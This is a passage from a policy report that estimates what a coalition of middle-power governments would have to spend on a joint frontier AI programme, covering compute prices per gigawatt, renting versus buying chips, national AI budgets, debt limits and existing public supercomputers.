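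Pay at that level is in the range of what competitors pay. OpenAI granted its employees more than $2.3 billion in stock in the first quarter of 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). That is about $9 billion a year before salaries, compared with $16 billion a year for everything in Leicht's plan. A public project has no valuable shares to offer, so it would have to pay cash. The estimate is probably high for 3,000 people, though less so if OpenAI's stock grants keep doubling.

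None of the $80 billion for political compensation would be spent on building AI. Leicht describes it as, in effect, a package of bribes to keep voters and industries from turning against the project. It would cap what households pay for the extra electricity demand, make power cheaper for industry and pay dividends to people whom AI harms. Without it, the programme would cost $406 billion to $431 billion. There is a good case for leaving it out of a comparison with a company's costs, especially since governments were already considering some of these subsidies, but a finance ministry would still have to find the money.

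Other items look too small. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to run. At that rate, a fleet that grew steadily from nothing to 5.5 GW over four years would cost about $10 billion to run, but Leicht allows $3 billion for electricity and nothing for maintenance. He also has no line for training data, although Abecassis and colleagues describe expert-labelled data as the most expensive kind and the hardest to get. He includes $3 billion for foreign AI agents, but these may not be for sale. Leicht himself points out that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

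### Why the estimates differ

Final runs take only a small share of research compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, so a programme costs several times as much as the runs it produces. Suppose the coalition carries out one leading run a year from 2026 to 2029. Extending the projection by a year at the same growth rate puts the 2029 run at $15.9 billion and the four runs together at $26.5 billion. If final runs take 22.6 percent of research compute, as at MiniMax, the programme needs $117 billion of computing. If they take 9.6 percent, as at OpenAI, it needs $276 billion, which is the bottom of Leicht's range for chips and data centres. The two estimates are compatible, but their close agreement is partly luck, because the 2029 run accounts for 60 percent of the sum and its cost depends entirely on the growth rate.

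OpenAI's accounts provide a second check, one that includes staff. Its research and development cost $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 龙. Four years at that rate would cost $138 billion, or $516 billion if spending doubled every year. Leicht's total without political compensation falls between these figures, closer to the higher one. His project would also avoid some of a company's costs, such as sales and marketing, which accounted for nearly $6 billion of the roughly $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

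Leicht's estimate also includes the costs of starting late and working as a coalition, such as buying up existing firms and paying above-market rates for chips and staff. It covers the full purchase of the chips, while the cost of a training run includes only the hours the chips are used for that run. After four years the project would still own the computers, along with a laboratory that might be worth a great deal. Leicht compares this to Airbus, where the public carried the early risk and owned the result.

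Abecassis and colleagues give no total cost for a programme, writing only that the infrastructure would take "tens of billions". Based on evidence from 2026, that amount would pay for leading training runs and one large cluster, but keeping up with the frontier would cost hundreds of billions.

### The price of a gigawatt

Leicht's largest item implies a price of $46 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, or $52 billion at the midpoints. Published estimates are mostly lower. The investment firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion, while Nvidia had given investors a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI estimated $44 billion in November 2025, including $30 billion for computing hardware, and lowered its estimate to $38 billion in May 2026.

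Part of the spread depends on whether the gigawatts refer to the computing equipment or to the whole site, which draws about 1.3 times as much power. Epoch AI's $44 billion per gigawatt falls to about $30 billion when the whole site is counted. Leicht counts the whole site, so his 5 to 6 GW should cost $150 billion to $180 billion, little more than half of what he allows.

A second check, based on the number of chips, gives a different answer. Bernstein prices a rack of Nvidia's GB200 system at $5.9 million, including its share of the building. Each rack holds 72 chips, so 3 million chips fill about 41,700 racks and cost $246 billion. Leicht's range is only 12 to 22 percent above that. The two checks disagree because he allots too little power to his chips. At Bernstein's ratio of power to chips, 3 million of them would need about 7 GW. The second check is better because the chips provide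 the computing capacity, and the premium it leaves is about what one would expect for an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market.

Data centres with newer chips cost more per gigawatt. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects those with the next generation, Vera Rubin, to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That figure assumes 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or about 70 percent of the total. PC Gamer reported an outside estimate of $7.8 million per rack, including more than $2 million for memory. A more expensive gigawatt can still be a better purchase because it provides more computing power.

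These prices are all for American companies, but they should apply fairly well elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled data centre economics in ten countries and found that computing equipment makes up the large majority of the investment. Because that equipment costs about the same everywhere, national differences in wages and land prices have little effect. For a coalition, $50 billion per gigawatt is a reasonable central figure. An experienced buyer might pay $35 billion, and the top of Nvidia's range is $60 billion.

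### Buying or renting

A coalition could also rent computing capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, renting a gigawatt would cost about $24 billion a year, or $2.28 per H100-equivalent hour, slightly above the general price of $2.

Owning the same gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. This includes running costs, a commercial return on the capital, and the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The annual cost rises to $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Renting costs nearly twice as much as owning even if the chips last only three years.

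Renting would let research begin at once. Leicht sets aside $25 billion for early compute, which would last 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for SpaceXAI's chips in Memphis. At the average price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, the same sum would rent a gigawatt for about a year. Rents may now be falling. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared beside a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and sliding rental rates. A prolonged fall would help a latecomer most, because the leaders have signed multi-year contracts.

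Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a way to begin but warn that relying on foreign-owned computers creates serious vulnerabilities over time.

### What the test budgets buy

If 60 percent of each test budget goes to chips and data centres at $50 billion per gigawatt, the budgets of $25 billion, $100 billion and $500 billion buy 0.3, 1.2 and 6 GW. The formula is:

gigawatts = budget × share for compute ÷ cost per gigawatt

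Leicht's plan devotes close to 60 percent of its budget to computing, but the share varies among actual laboratories. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's revenue and losses imply that the company spent $9.7 billion in 2025. Its cloud bill was $6.8 billion, which puts computing at about 70 percent of the total. At OpenAI, computing made up only about 42 percent of research and development spending that year.

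| Share for compute | Cost per GW | $25 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $50 billion | 0.3 GW | 1.2 GW | 6 GW |
| 60% | $35 billion | 0.43 GW | 1.7 GW | 8.6 GW |
| 60% | $60 billion | 0.25 GW | 1 GW | 5 GW |
| 40% | $50 billion | 0.2 GW | 0.8 GW | 4 GW |
| 70% | $50 billion | 0.35 GW | 1.4 GW | 7 GW |
| 70% | $35 billion | 0.5 GW | 2 GW | 10 GW |
| 40% | $60 billion | 0.17 GW | 0.67 GW | 3.3 GW |

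The smallest budget falls short under every assumption. At best, it would pay for half a gigawatt of capacity, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than this budget provides for all purposes in a year and a half.

The middle budget buys about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the central case. That is somewhat more than OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025 and about half of what it will probably use a year later. The largest budget buys about 7.2 million, slightly more than OpenAI's whole expected fleet at the end of 2026, and a project with few customers could devote most of that compute to research. If the gigawatt figures cover whole sites, as in Leicht's plan, these chip counts fall by about a quarter.

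Assuming that every budget spends the same share on compute makes the smaller budgets look more adequate than they are, because a research team does not shrink in proportion to its computers. After chips and data centres, the $100 billion budget has $40 billion left, which would not cover Leicht's $65 billion for staff. Paying that in full would leave $35 billion for computing, or 0.7 GW. The $25 billion budget has $10 billion left, enough to employ about 750 technical staff at Leicht's rates, with nothing for founders, firms, data or electricity. A coalition with either budget would have to recruit a much smaller team, or one that accepts much lower pay.

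The coalition's computing power also depends on when it buys its chips. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, a coalition that spreads its purchases evenly over four years ends up with twice the computing power of one that buys everything at the start. But the chips bought later have less time to run, so the total amount of computing over the four years is almost the same in both cases, ignoring construction time. Buying everything at the start gives researchers more computing power in the first two years.

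Renting chips would give the coalition about as much total computing over four years as buying them, but a buyer would still own the chips afterwards. With 60 percent of the money and rents of $24 billion per gigawatt-year, the three budgets would rent 0.16, 0.6 and 3.1 GW for the full four years. That is about half the capacity they could buy, but a fleet built steadily over the period would average only half its final size.

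Those chips will need replacing. At Epoch AI's annual cost of ownership, keeping a 6 GW fleet at the same size costs about $51 billion a year, with a range of $42 billion to $78 billion depending on how long the chips last. The central figure for a 1.2 GW fleet is about $10 billion a year. Governments that borrow more cheaply than companies would pay somewhat less. Unless the models earn money, governments would have to keep paying after the fourth year.

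## How much public money middle powers could combine

By late 2026, the governments in the wide pool had committed or planned about $11 billion a year for AI computers and models. That is more than the smallest test budget of $6.25 billion a year, but less than half the middle one of $25 billion. They could put little of this money into a joint project, because they have promised most of it to national companies, universities and public services. They could raise far more if they chose to, and recent defence and energy budgets suggest how much.

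### From a headline to a budget line

Announcements of national AI investment often mix public money with private pledges and spending on neighbouring industries. In June 2026 the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, announced three "mega-projects" costing 1,558 trillion won, or nearly $1.2 trillion (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*). The projects cover semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The chairmen of Samsung and SK, the country's two big chip makers, appeared beside the president.

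The government itself plans to spend 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) on these projects and on AI in 2027. Much of that has little to do with training a model. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) lists 611 billion won to stabilise the electricity grid, 250 billion for the state water company and 2.6 trillion for a semiconductor account. The science ministry's AI budget is 9.42 trillion won, or 57 percent of the government's AI spending, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The ministry allots 5.59 trillion of this ($4.2 billion) to top-tier models and the technology behind them. The rest pays for AI services, university programmes, an international AI hub and the ministry's part of the mega-projects.

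The 5.59 trillion won includes 3.85 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation chips and 0.8 trillion for training data, the two items a frontier project would need most. Together they cost $3.5 billion, about 0.3 percent of the figure announced in June. The June figure covers more than one year, but even ten years of spending at this rate would be only 3 percent of it.

The National Assembly has at least voted for this money. It passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The ministry's 9.4 trillion won for AI was still in place the next day, when *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026) reported industry calls for the government to buy Korean AI as well as pay for its development.

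The budget allows about $290,000 per chip, more than twice the price implied by Foxconn's estimate of $9.1 million per rack, assuming 72 chips per rack, so the budget line may also include buildings, networking or several years of running costs. At the central price of $50 billion per gigawatt, the same money would buy about 70,000 H100-equivalents, or 8 percent of what OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025.

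### Europe

The European Union's InvestAI initiative of February 2025 aims to mobilise 200 billion euros. Of this, 20 billion was for four or five AI gigafactories, large data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Euronews (2025) reported that private investors would supply about 70 percent of the 20 billion, which leaves about 6 billion euros of public money, or 3 percent of the 200 billion.

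The plan had grown by July 2026, when the European Commission offered 10 billion euros ($11.4 billion) of public money for seven gigafactories and hoped to attract another 20 billion from private investors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EU Lays Out $11.4 Billion For 7 AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, that would come to about 4.3 billion euros per site, within the Council of the EU's estimate of 3 to 5 billion. Bids were due on 12 November, and construction is to start in 2027.

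Some of this money was already set aside for other purposes. The Commission's first contribution to InvestAI comes from existing programmes for research, digital technology and investment guarantees, according to Datacenter Forum's *EU launches InvestAI to mobilise €200 billion investment in AI*. Member states may add money from their cohesion funds, which support poorer regions. The EU can also redirect unused funds, if there are any, to gigafactories, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*.

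The EU and its member states are jointly funding a second sum of 10 billion euros for the "AI Factories", smaller centres built around public supercomputers. If they spend it evenly over the EU's 2021–2027 budget period, it comes to about $1.6 billion a year.

Adding French and German budgets to these sums would count much of the money twice. The 10 billion euros for gigafactories already combines EU and national funds from eighteen member states, including France and Germany, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. Supercomputer funding also mixes EU and national money. Germany's JUPITER cost about 500 million euros, half from the EU's supercomputing body and half from the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. France is paying for its next large machine, Alice Recoque, in a similar way.

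The much larger French figure of 109 billion euros, which President Macron announced in February 2025, is private investment, much of it foreign. It includes 30 to 50 billion euros from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus. Such projects bring jobs and tax revenue, but the owners decide who uses the chips. If the owner is American, Washington can order it to stop serving foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026.

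### Canada, Britain, Japan and Australia

Canada has announced some of its money more than once. Its 2024 compute strategy provides 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) divides this into 700 million for private data centres, 300 million to subsidise companies' computing bills and up to 1 billion for public machines. The 2025 budget then proposed 925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but 800 million of that was already in the compute strategy, as 705 million for a supercomputer and 95 million for a secure facility. The Dais' *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* calculates that almost 90 percent of the budget's direct AI funding was not new.

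In June 2026 the government promised another 700 million for the subsidy fund, and in November its AI minister announced the expansion again. Counting each dollar once, all these announcements total 2.8 billion Canadian dollars, or about 340 million US dollars a year until 2030. Simply adding them up gives 4.3 billion Canadian dollars because some repeat the same money.

The 2026 budget instead promises Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity, compared with the 300 megawatts of AI data centres the country has now. According to Nichols (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, the government would use backstops and offtake agreements rather than buy this capacity. These guarantee that a data centre's future output will have a paying customer. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the capacity would cost $25 billion to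 build, as much as the smallest test budget. Guarantees attract private capital for far less than that if the customers pay, but they leave the capacity with Canadian start-ups and private owners.

The British government has allocated £2 billion for AI from 2026–27 to 2029–30. About £1 billion of this is for public computing and up to £500 million is for a Sovereign AI Unit, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, which also lists £750 million for a supercomputer. Together these come to more than £2 billion, so part of the supercomputer probably has separate funding. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion also has to pay for university courses, fellowships and the adoption of AI in public services.

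The government would provide 1 trillion yen of Japan's planned 3 trillion yen ($19 billion) AI project, according to The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project*. This public money, spread over five years from fiscal 2026, is for a new company that will train the country's largest model. The technology company SoftBank will lead the new company, which more than ten Japanese firms will own. SoftBank would spend the other 2 trillion yen on data centres. The draft budget for 2026 was expected to include more than 300 billion yen, according to Malay Mail (2025), so future parliaments still have to approve most of the public money.

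Australia has no comparable programme. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 lists about 460 million Australian dollars in existing funding, much of it for research and for helping businesses adopt AI. Amazon alone has promised to invest 20 billion Australian dollars in the country's data centres between 2025 and 2029.

### The pooled sum

The table converts each programme's funding into an annual average in US dollars. The EU has not published a spending schedule for the gigafactories, so the calculation assumes the money is spent over four years from 2027.

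| Programme | Public money | Years | What it buys | Status | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, including French and German money | €10 billion | Four, from 2027 (assumed) | About a third of the cost of seven data centres | Offered to bidders | 2.9 |
| EU AI Factories, including French and German money | €10 billion | 2021–2027 (assumed) | Public supercomputers and support for users | Largely committed | 1.6 |
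| Canada | C$2.8 billion | 2024–2030 | Compute subsidies, private data centres, public machines | C$0.7 billion first announced in June 2026, the rest in earlier budgets | 0.3 |
| Australia | A$0.46 billion | Several | Research and adoption | Existing programmes | under 0.1 |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion | 2026–2030 | Public computing, start-ups, skills, adoption | Allocated in the spending review | 0.7 |
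| Japan | ¥1 trillion | 2026–2030 | Support for one national model company | Planned, with a first instalment in the draft 2026 budget | 1.3 |
| South Korea | 5.59 trillion won | 2027 | Chips, data, model research | Appropriated | 4.2 |

The core pool has about $5 billion a year and the wide pool about $11 billion. Norway and Switzerland have good research computers, but their AI programmes are too small to change the total.

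South Korea spends almost as much as the entire core pool, whose combined economy is more than thirteen times larger. The wide pool's total is therefore uncertain, because Leicht doubts that South Korea would join and because the South Korean figure covers only one year. South Korea's AI budget nearly tripled to 9.9 trillion won in 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025), and the science ministry's 57 percent share implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won in 2027.

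The sum leaves out Canada's one-off purchase of a stake in Cohere and the guarantees for the 500 megawatts. Including both would not bring the core pool near the $25 billion a year that OpenAI is probably spending on research compute in 2026.

### What could move into a joint project

Users are already waiting for most of the computing that the $11 billion pays for. According to the OECD, South Korea shares its state-bought chips among universities, research institutes and companies, which apply through an online platform. In Britain, the government's Sovereign AI Fund received more than 200 applications from start-ups in three months, for a total of 67 million chip-hours. That is only a fifth of what a training run like Grok 4's needs, but a minister who gave the machines to a multinational laboratory would still have to turn all of these applicants away.

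Industrial policy is a bigger obstacle, because a government that spends money to have its own model will not readily spend it on a share of someone else's. Japan's trillion yen supports a company owned by Japanese firms. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Canada covers up to 80 percent of a company's cloud bill if the provider is Canadian-owned, but only up to 50 percent for other eligible providers. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Lee called South Korea's planned model a national strategic asset.

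A generous estimate would include half of the public money for gigafactories, Canada's C$705 million supercomputer, Britain's Sovereign AI Unit and half of South Korea's budget for chips and data. That comes to about $1.5 billion a year for the core pool and $3.5 billion for the wide pool, just under a third of each total. This assumes the EU can reserve part of the gigafactories for the project, even though private investors will own most of them, and that South Korea will halve its national effort. A tenth of each total, or $0.5 billion and $1.1 billion a year, seems more realistic.

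Under the generous estimate, the core pool would provide about $6 billion over four years and the wide pool about $14 billion. Both fall short of $25 billion, so a joint project of any useful size needs new money.

### What governments could raise

The core pool has a combined GDP of about $25 trillion and the wide pool about $37 trillion, based on International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025. Governments at all levels spend roughly $12 trillion in the core pool and $16.5 trillion in the wide pool.

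| Test budget | Per year | Share of core GDP | Share of core public spending | Share of wide GDP | Share of wide public spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $6.25 billion | 0.025% | 0.05% | 0.017% | 0.04% |
| $100 billion | $25 billion | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| $500 billion | $125 billion | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.34% | 0.76% |

Even the largest budget would take only one percent of the core pool's public spending, or about $240 a year per inhabitant. Governments have recently spent more than this on other things.

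Germany created a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces in 2022 and another of 500 billion for infrastructure and climate in 2025. The second fund is worth about $570 billion, more than the largest test budget, but Germany will spend it over twelve years. That is about 1 percent of Germany's GDP a year, twice the share that the core pool would have to spend on the largest test budget. Defence spending by EU members rose from 343 billion euros in 2024 to an estimated 381 billion in 2025. That increase of about $43 billion would easily cover the annual cost of the middle test budget, and three such increases would cover that of the largest.

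Energy support was even larger. EU governments set aside 651 billion euros (about $740 billion) between September 2021 and January 2023 to protect households and companies from high energy prices, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank.

The most recent example, from South Korea, did not involve an emergency. The country's 2027 budget creates a "Future Fund", which the government proposed at 162.3 trillion won ($122 billion). One middle power has thus set up a fund larger than the middle test budget. Most of the money is extra tax revenue from the boom in semiconductors, an industry that sells chips to the leading AI companies. The fund also has to support young people, education and regional development, and the opposition wanted to use the revenue to repay debt instead. The final deal cut the fund's spending programme by 6.4 trillion won (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다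 4.1조 순증*), which is more than the budget for top-tier models.

Canada also makes large commitments when the purpose is popular. Its 2026 budget proposes 142.1 billion Canadian dollars of new spending, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CanCon, espionage and Trudeau's archives* (2026). It adds 52 billion for electrification, of which 38.5 billion is tax credits (Reevely, *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada’s electricity capacity by 2050*, 2026). The electrification money is worth more than the smallest test budget, even though Canada has less than a tenth of the core pool's GDP.

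These precedents prove that the money exists, but they make a joint AI project look easier than it would be. Energy support went directly to voters, and each government spent it at home. The German fund repairs German railways and bridges. By contrast, about two thirds of the cost of a data centre goes on computing hardware, most of it designed in the US, and only a few members would host the sites. A finance minister in a country without a site would be asking taxpayers to buy foreign chips for a building in another country. The best parallel is the EU's recovery fund of 2020, for which member states borrowed about 750 billion euros together, but it took a pandemic to get them to agree, and most of the money returned to national budgets.

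### Debt

Debt limits matter more for some members than for the pools as a whole. Borrowing the entire $500 billion would add 2 percentage points to the core pool's debt as a share of GDP, or 1.4 points to the wide pool's. The difficulty is that the members' starting positions vary enormously. Government of Canada's *Budget 2025* (2025) reproduces the IMF's figures for net debt, which is what governments owe minus their financial assets:

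| Country | Net public debt, 2025, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Japan | 130.1% |
| Italy | 126.9% |
| France | 108.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.6% |
| Germany | 48.7% |
| Canada | 13.3% |

Stan reported that South Korea expects gross debt of 48.3 percent of GDP in 2027 and a deficit of only 0.1 percent. Germany, Canada and South Korea could therefore borrow for such a project easily, while France and Italy would have to cut other spending or risk losing their lenders' confidence. If France and Italy contributed nothing, the rest of the core pool would have to pay 0.65 percent of its GDP a year for the largest budget instead of 0.5 percent. The other countries could afford that, but they might reasonably object to covering the shares of two of the EU's largest economies.

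EU rules also restrict deficits. The Commission has allowed members to exceed the limits by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year for defence until 2028, and an exemption a third of that size would cover the largest test budget. Governments could also buy shares in a joint company. If they invest on terms a private investor would accept, the accounting rules usually treat the purchase as an exchange of one asset for another, so it adds to debt but not to the deficit. That treatment would be hard to justify for the $80 billion of political compensation in Leicht's plan or for a laboratory with no customers.

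### Pension funds and venture capital

Canada's net debt is low partly because the calculation subtracts the assets of its public pension funds. Those assets belong to future pensioners, and the government cannot spend them. The same problem arises throughout the pools. Norway's sovereign fund holds about $2 trillion, four times the largest test budget, and Australian pension funds hold more than 4 trillion Australian dollars. The managers of these funds must seek good returns and spread risk, and Norway's fund may invest only abroad and almost entirely in listed securities.

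Pension funds could still pay for part of a project. Buildings, power lines and generators last for decades and earn steady rents, which suits these funds, particularly if a government guarantees the rent, as Canada proposes to do. Chips are harder to finance this way because they may be worth little after three to seven years. Hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost, so pension money could plausibly cover a large part of the remaining third, and governments would have to bear most of the risk on the rest.

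Canada's new sovereign wealth fund will be able to invest in "national champions", according to the Canadian Franchise Association's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). Canada's AI strategy also creates a 500 million Canadian dollar fund for promising start-ups. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, welcomed this fund as filling a gap, because Canada constantly loses entrepreneurs and companies to the United States. The 500 million dollars would pay for about three days of Anthropic's computing at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, which gives an idea of how shallow the market is.

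American laboratories raise most of their money from private investors, who expect to sell their shares at a profit. A middle-power project would find few such investors at home and would have to offer them more than the chance to support a public mission. Governments therefore cannot assume that public money will attract a larger sum of private money, as the EU does when it expects two private euros for every public one. That ratio may be realistic for a data centre that rents out its chips, but it is much less realistic for a laboratory that starts behind the leaders.

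### Gulf capital

The sovereign funds of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait together hold several trillion dollars, and their governments can decide quickly. The Emirates have promised 30 to 50 billion euros for one French campus, at least three times all the public money for the EU's gigafactories. If Gulf investors paid a fifth of the largest test budget, the core pool's contribution would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 percent of GDP.

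There are good reasons to count Gulf money separately. Gulf funds already own shares in American AI companies, and the Emirates are building a large data centre with OpenAI that depends on American export licences. The United States could threaten those licences if the Emirates financed a rival. An investor that pays $100 billion will also want a say in where the computers are located and who may use the model. Leicht proposes selling outsiders guaranteed access without full votes, which a customer might accept but which is a poor offer to the largest shareholder. A coalition that pools its money to avoid depending on one foreign government should be wary of coming to depend on another. The risk would be lower if Gulf investors held only a minority stake in the data centres, with no rights over the model.

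### What this means for each test budget

**$25 billion** is less than the wide pool has already committed or planned for AI computing and models over four years. The core pool has committed or planned about $20 billion. Almost none of this money is for a joint project. Redirecting existing programmes would raise at most about half of the $25 billion, but the rest is small enough for governments to find in an ordinary budget round. However, $25 billion would buy only 0.3 gigawatts in the central case, which is too little to reach frontier training scale.

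**$100 billion** is possible with a political decision. The core pool would have to spend five times what it now spends on AI computing and models, or the wide pool a little more than twice what it now spends. At 0.1 percent of the core pool's GDP, the sum is well below the recent increase in European defence spending and does not depend on France or Italy borrowing heavily. Governments would need to believe that the project was worth more than the railways, weapons or tax cuts the money could otherwise fund, and none of the budgets for 2027 suggests that they do yet.

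Spending **$500 billion** over four years would be comparable only to emergency spending and Germany's infrastructure fund. To reach $125 billion a year, the core pool would have to spend about 25 times as much as it does now, and the wide pool about 11 times as much. That is still 13 percent of what TrendForce expects nine technology companies to spend in 2026. Leicht's prediction that governments will not pay this looks right unless something frightens them more than the suspension of June 2026 did. Energy support ended when prices fell, but a 6-gigawatt fleet would continue to cost about $51 billion a year after the first four years, or 0.2 percent of the core pool's GDP, for as long as the coalition kept it.

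## Whether existing public computers could train one model together

The governments in both pools already own supercomputers, so they could in principle start a joint project without a new budget. The larger machines in the wide pool have about as much computing power as 94,000 H100s, enough on paper to train Grok 4 in just over five months. But they are spread over about ten sites in Europe and East Asia, contain several kinds of chip and are already in use for other work.

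### Compute by country

In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's known computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on the same data, puts the European Union below 5 percent and all other countries combined at 5 percent.

Epoch AI has since found a better method, which uses customs records to track chips leaving Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips. By this count, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has 18 percent of the chips but a much smaller share of the computing power,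 because its chips are weaker.

That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, including the Gulf states and India. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, 18 percent would be 3.6 million. Even a quarter of that would be far more than middle-power governments own. The gap exists because customs records show where chips are but not who controls them, and the American hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI compute, have some of their data centres abroad. A European government can rent chips in an American company's data centre on its own soil, but it cannot simply assign them to a joint project.

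### Where the figure of 79,000 comes from

Abecassis and colleagues give a much smaller number for the middle powers. Their chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom). That last group matches neither the core pool nor the wide pool.

The three figures add up to about 1.4 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. The chart therefore covers less than a tenth of the total.

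The reason is that it uses a list of known clusters, which Epoch AI compiled from news reports, papers and supercomputer rankings. Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* now marks the dataset as deprecated. The dataset leaves out recent clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents and includes some that lack the internal network needed for the most demanding AI work.

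The list seems to have missed about the same proportion everywhere. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That total would be about 2 million, nearly nine times the chart's figure. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats the Chinese data as a lower bound. The United States, with three quarters of 15 million, would have about 11 million, ten times the chart's figure. The chart's totals were therefore far too low, but its national shares were roughly right, which is consistent with *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which called the distribution "broadly representative".

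If the same correction applies to the other six countries, they had perhaps 800,000 H100-equivalents, most of them privately owned. Public supercomputers are much easier to find than private ones because their operators publicise them. The figure of 79,000 is therefore far too low as a total for the six countries, but it roughly matches what their governments own.

Some published rankings err in the other direction. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the world's stock, and the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million. The ranking uses the same Epoch AI dataset, which also lists planned sites. One campus planned for Abu Dhabi accounts for about 20 million of the Emirati total, and a project within that campus was probably counted again, adding another 2.5 million. South Korea's 5.1 million equals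 the estimate for a 3-gigawatt site that was still only planned. France's 2.4 million is almost exactly the sum of four planned projects.

These numbers have spread to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, which says the ten leading countries "collectively operate" 496 clusters with the computing power of 79 million H100s. Both totals match the sums in TRG's table. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids the problem by separately counting chips that are deployed, being installed or announced.

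### The public machines

The table lists the main machines governments could contribute. It converts other chips to H100 equivalents by their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the precision used earlier to calculate Grok 4's training time.

| Machine | Country | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Status | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | Running | German and other European scientists |
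| Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 | Italy, Finland, Spain | 13,824 Nvidia A100, 11,912 AMD MI250X, 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 13,000 | Running | European researchers and companies |
| Alice Recoque | France | AMD MI430X | not counted | Expected in 2027 | Scientists, industry and public bodies |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 11,000 | Running | Swiss and international researchers |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | Running | British researchers and start-ups |
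| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6,100 | Running | Japanese researchers and companies |
| KISTI-6 | South Korea | 8,496 Nvidia GH200 | 8,500 | Planned for 2026 | South Korean researchers |
| Chips the state bought in 2025 | South Korea | 10,080 Nvidia B200, 3,056 Nvidia H200 | 26,000 | Hosted by private cloud companies | Universities, institutes and companies |

The core pool's machines add up to about 37,000 H100-equivalents and the wide pool's to about 94,000. Canada's university clusters have only hundreds of H100s each, too few to change the result. South Korea, a doubtful member, accounts for more than a third of the wide pool's total.

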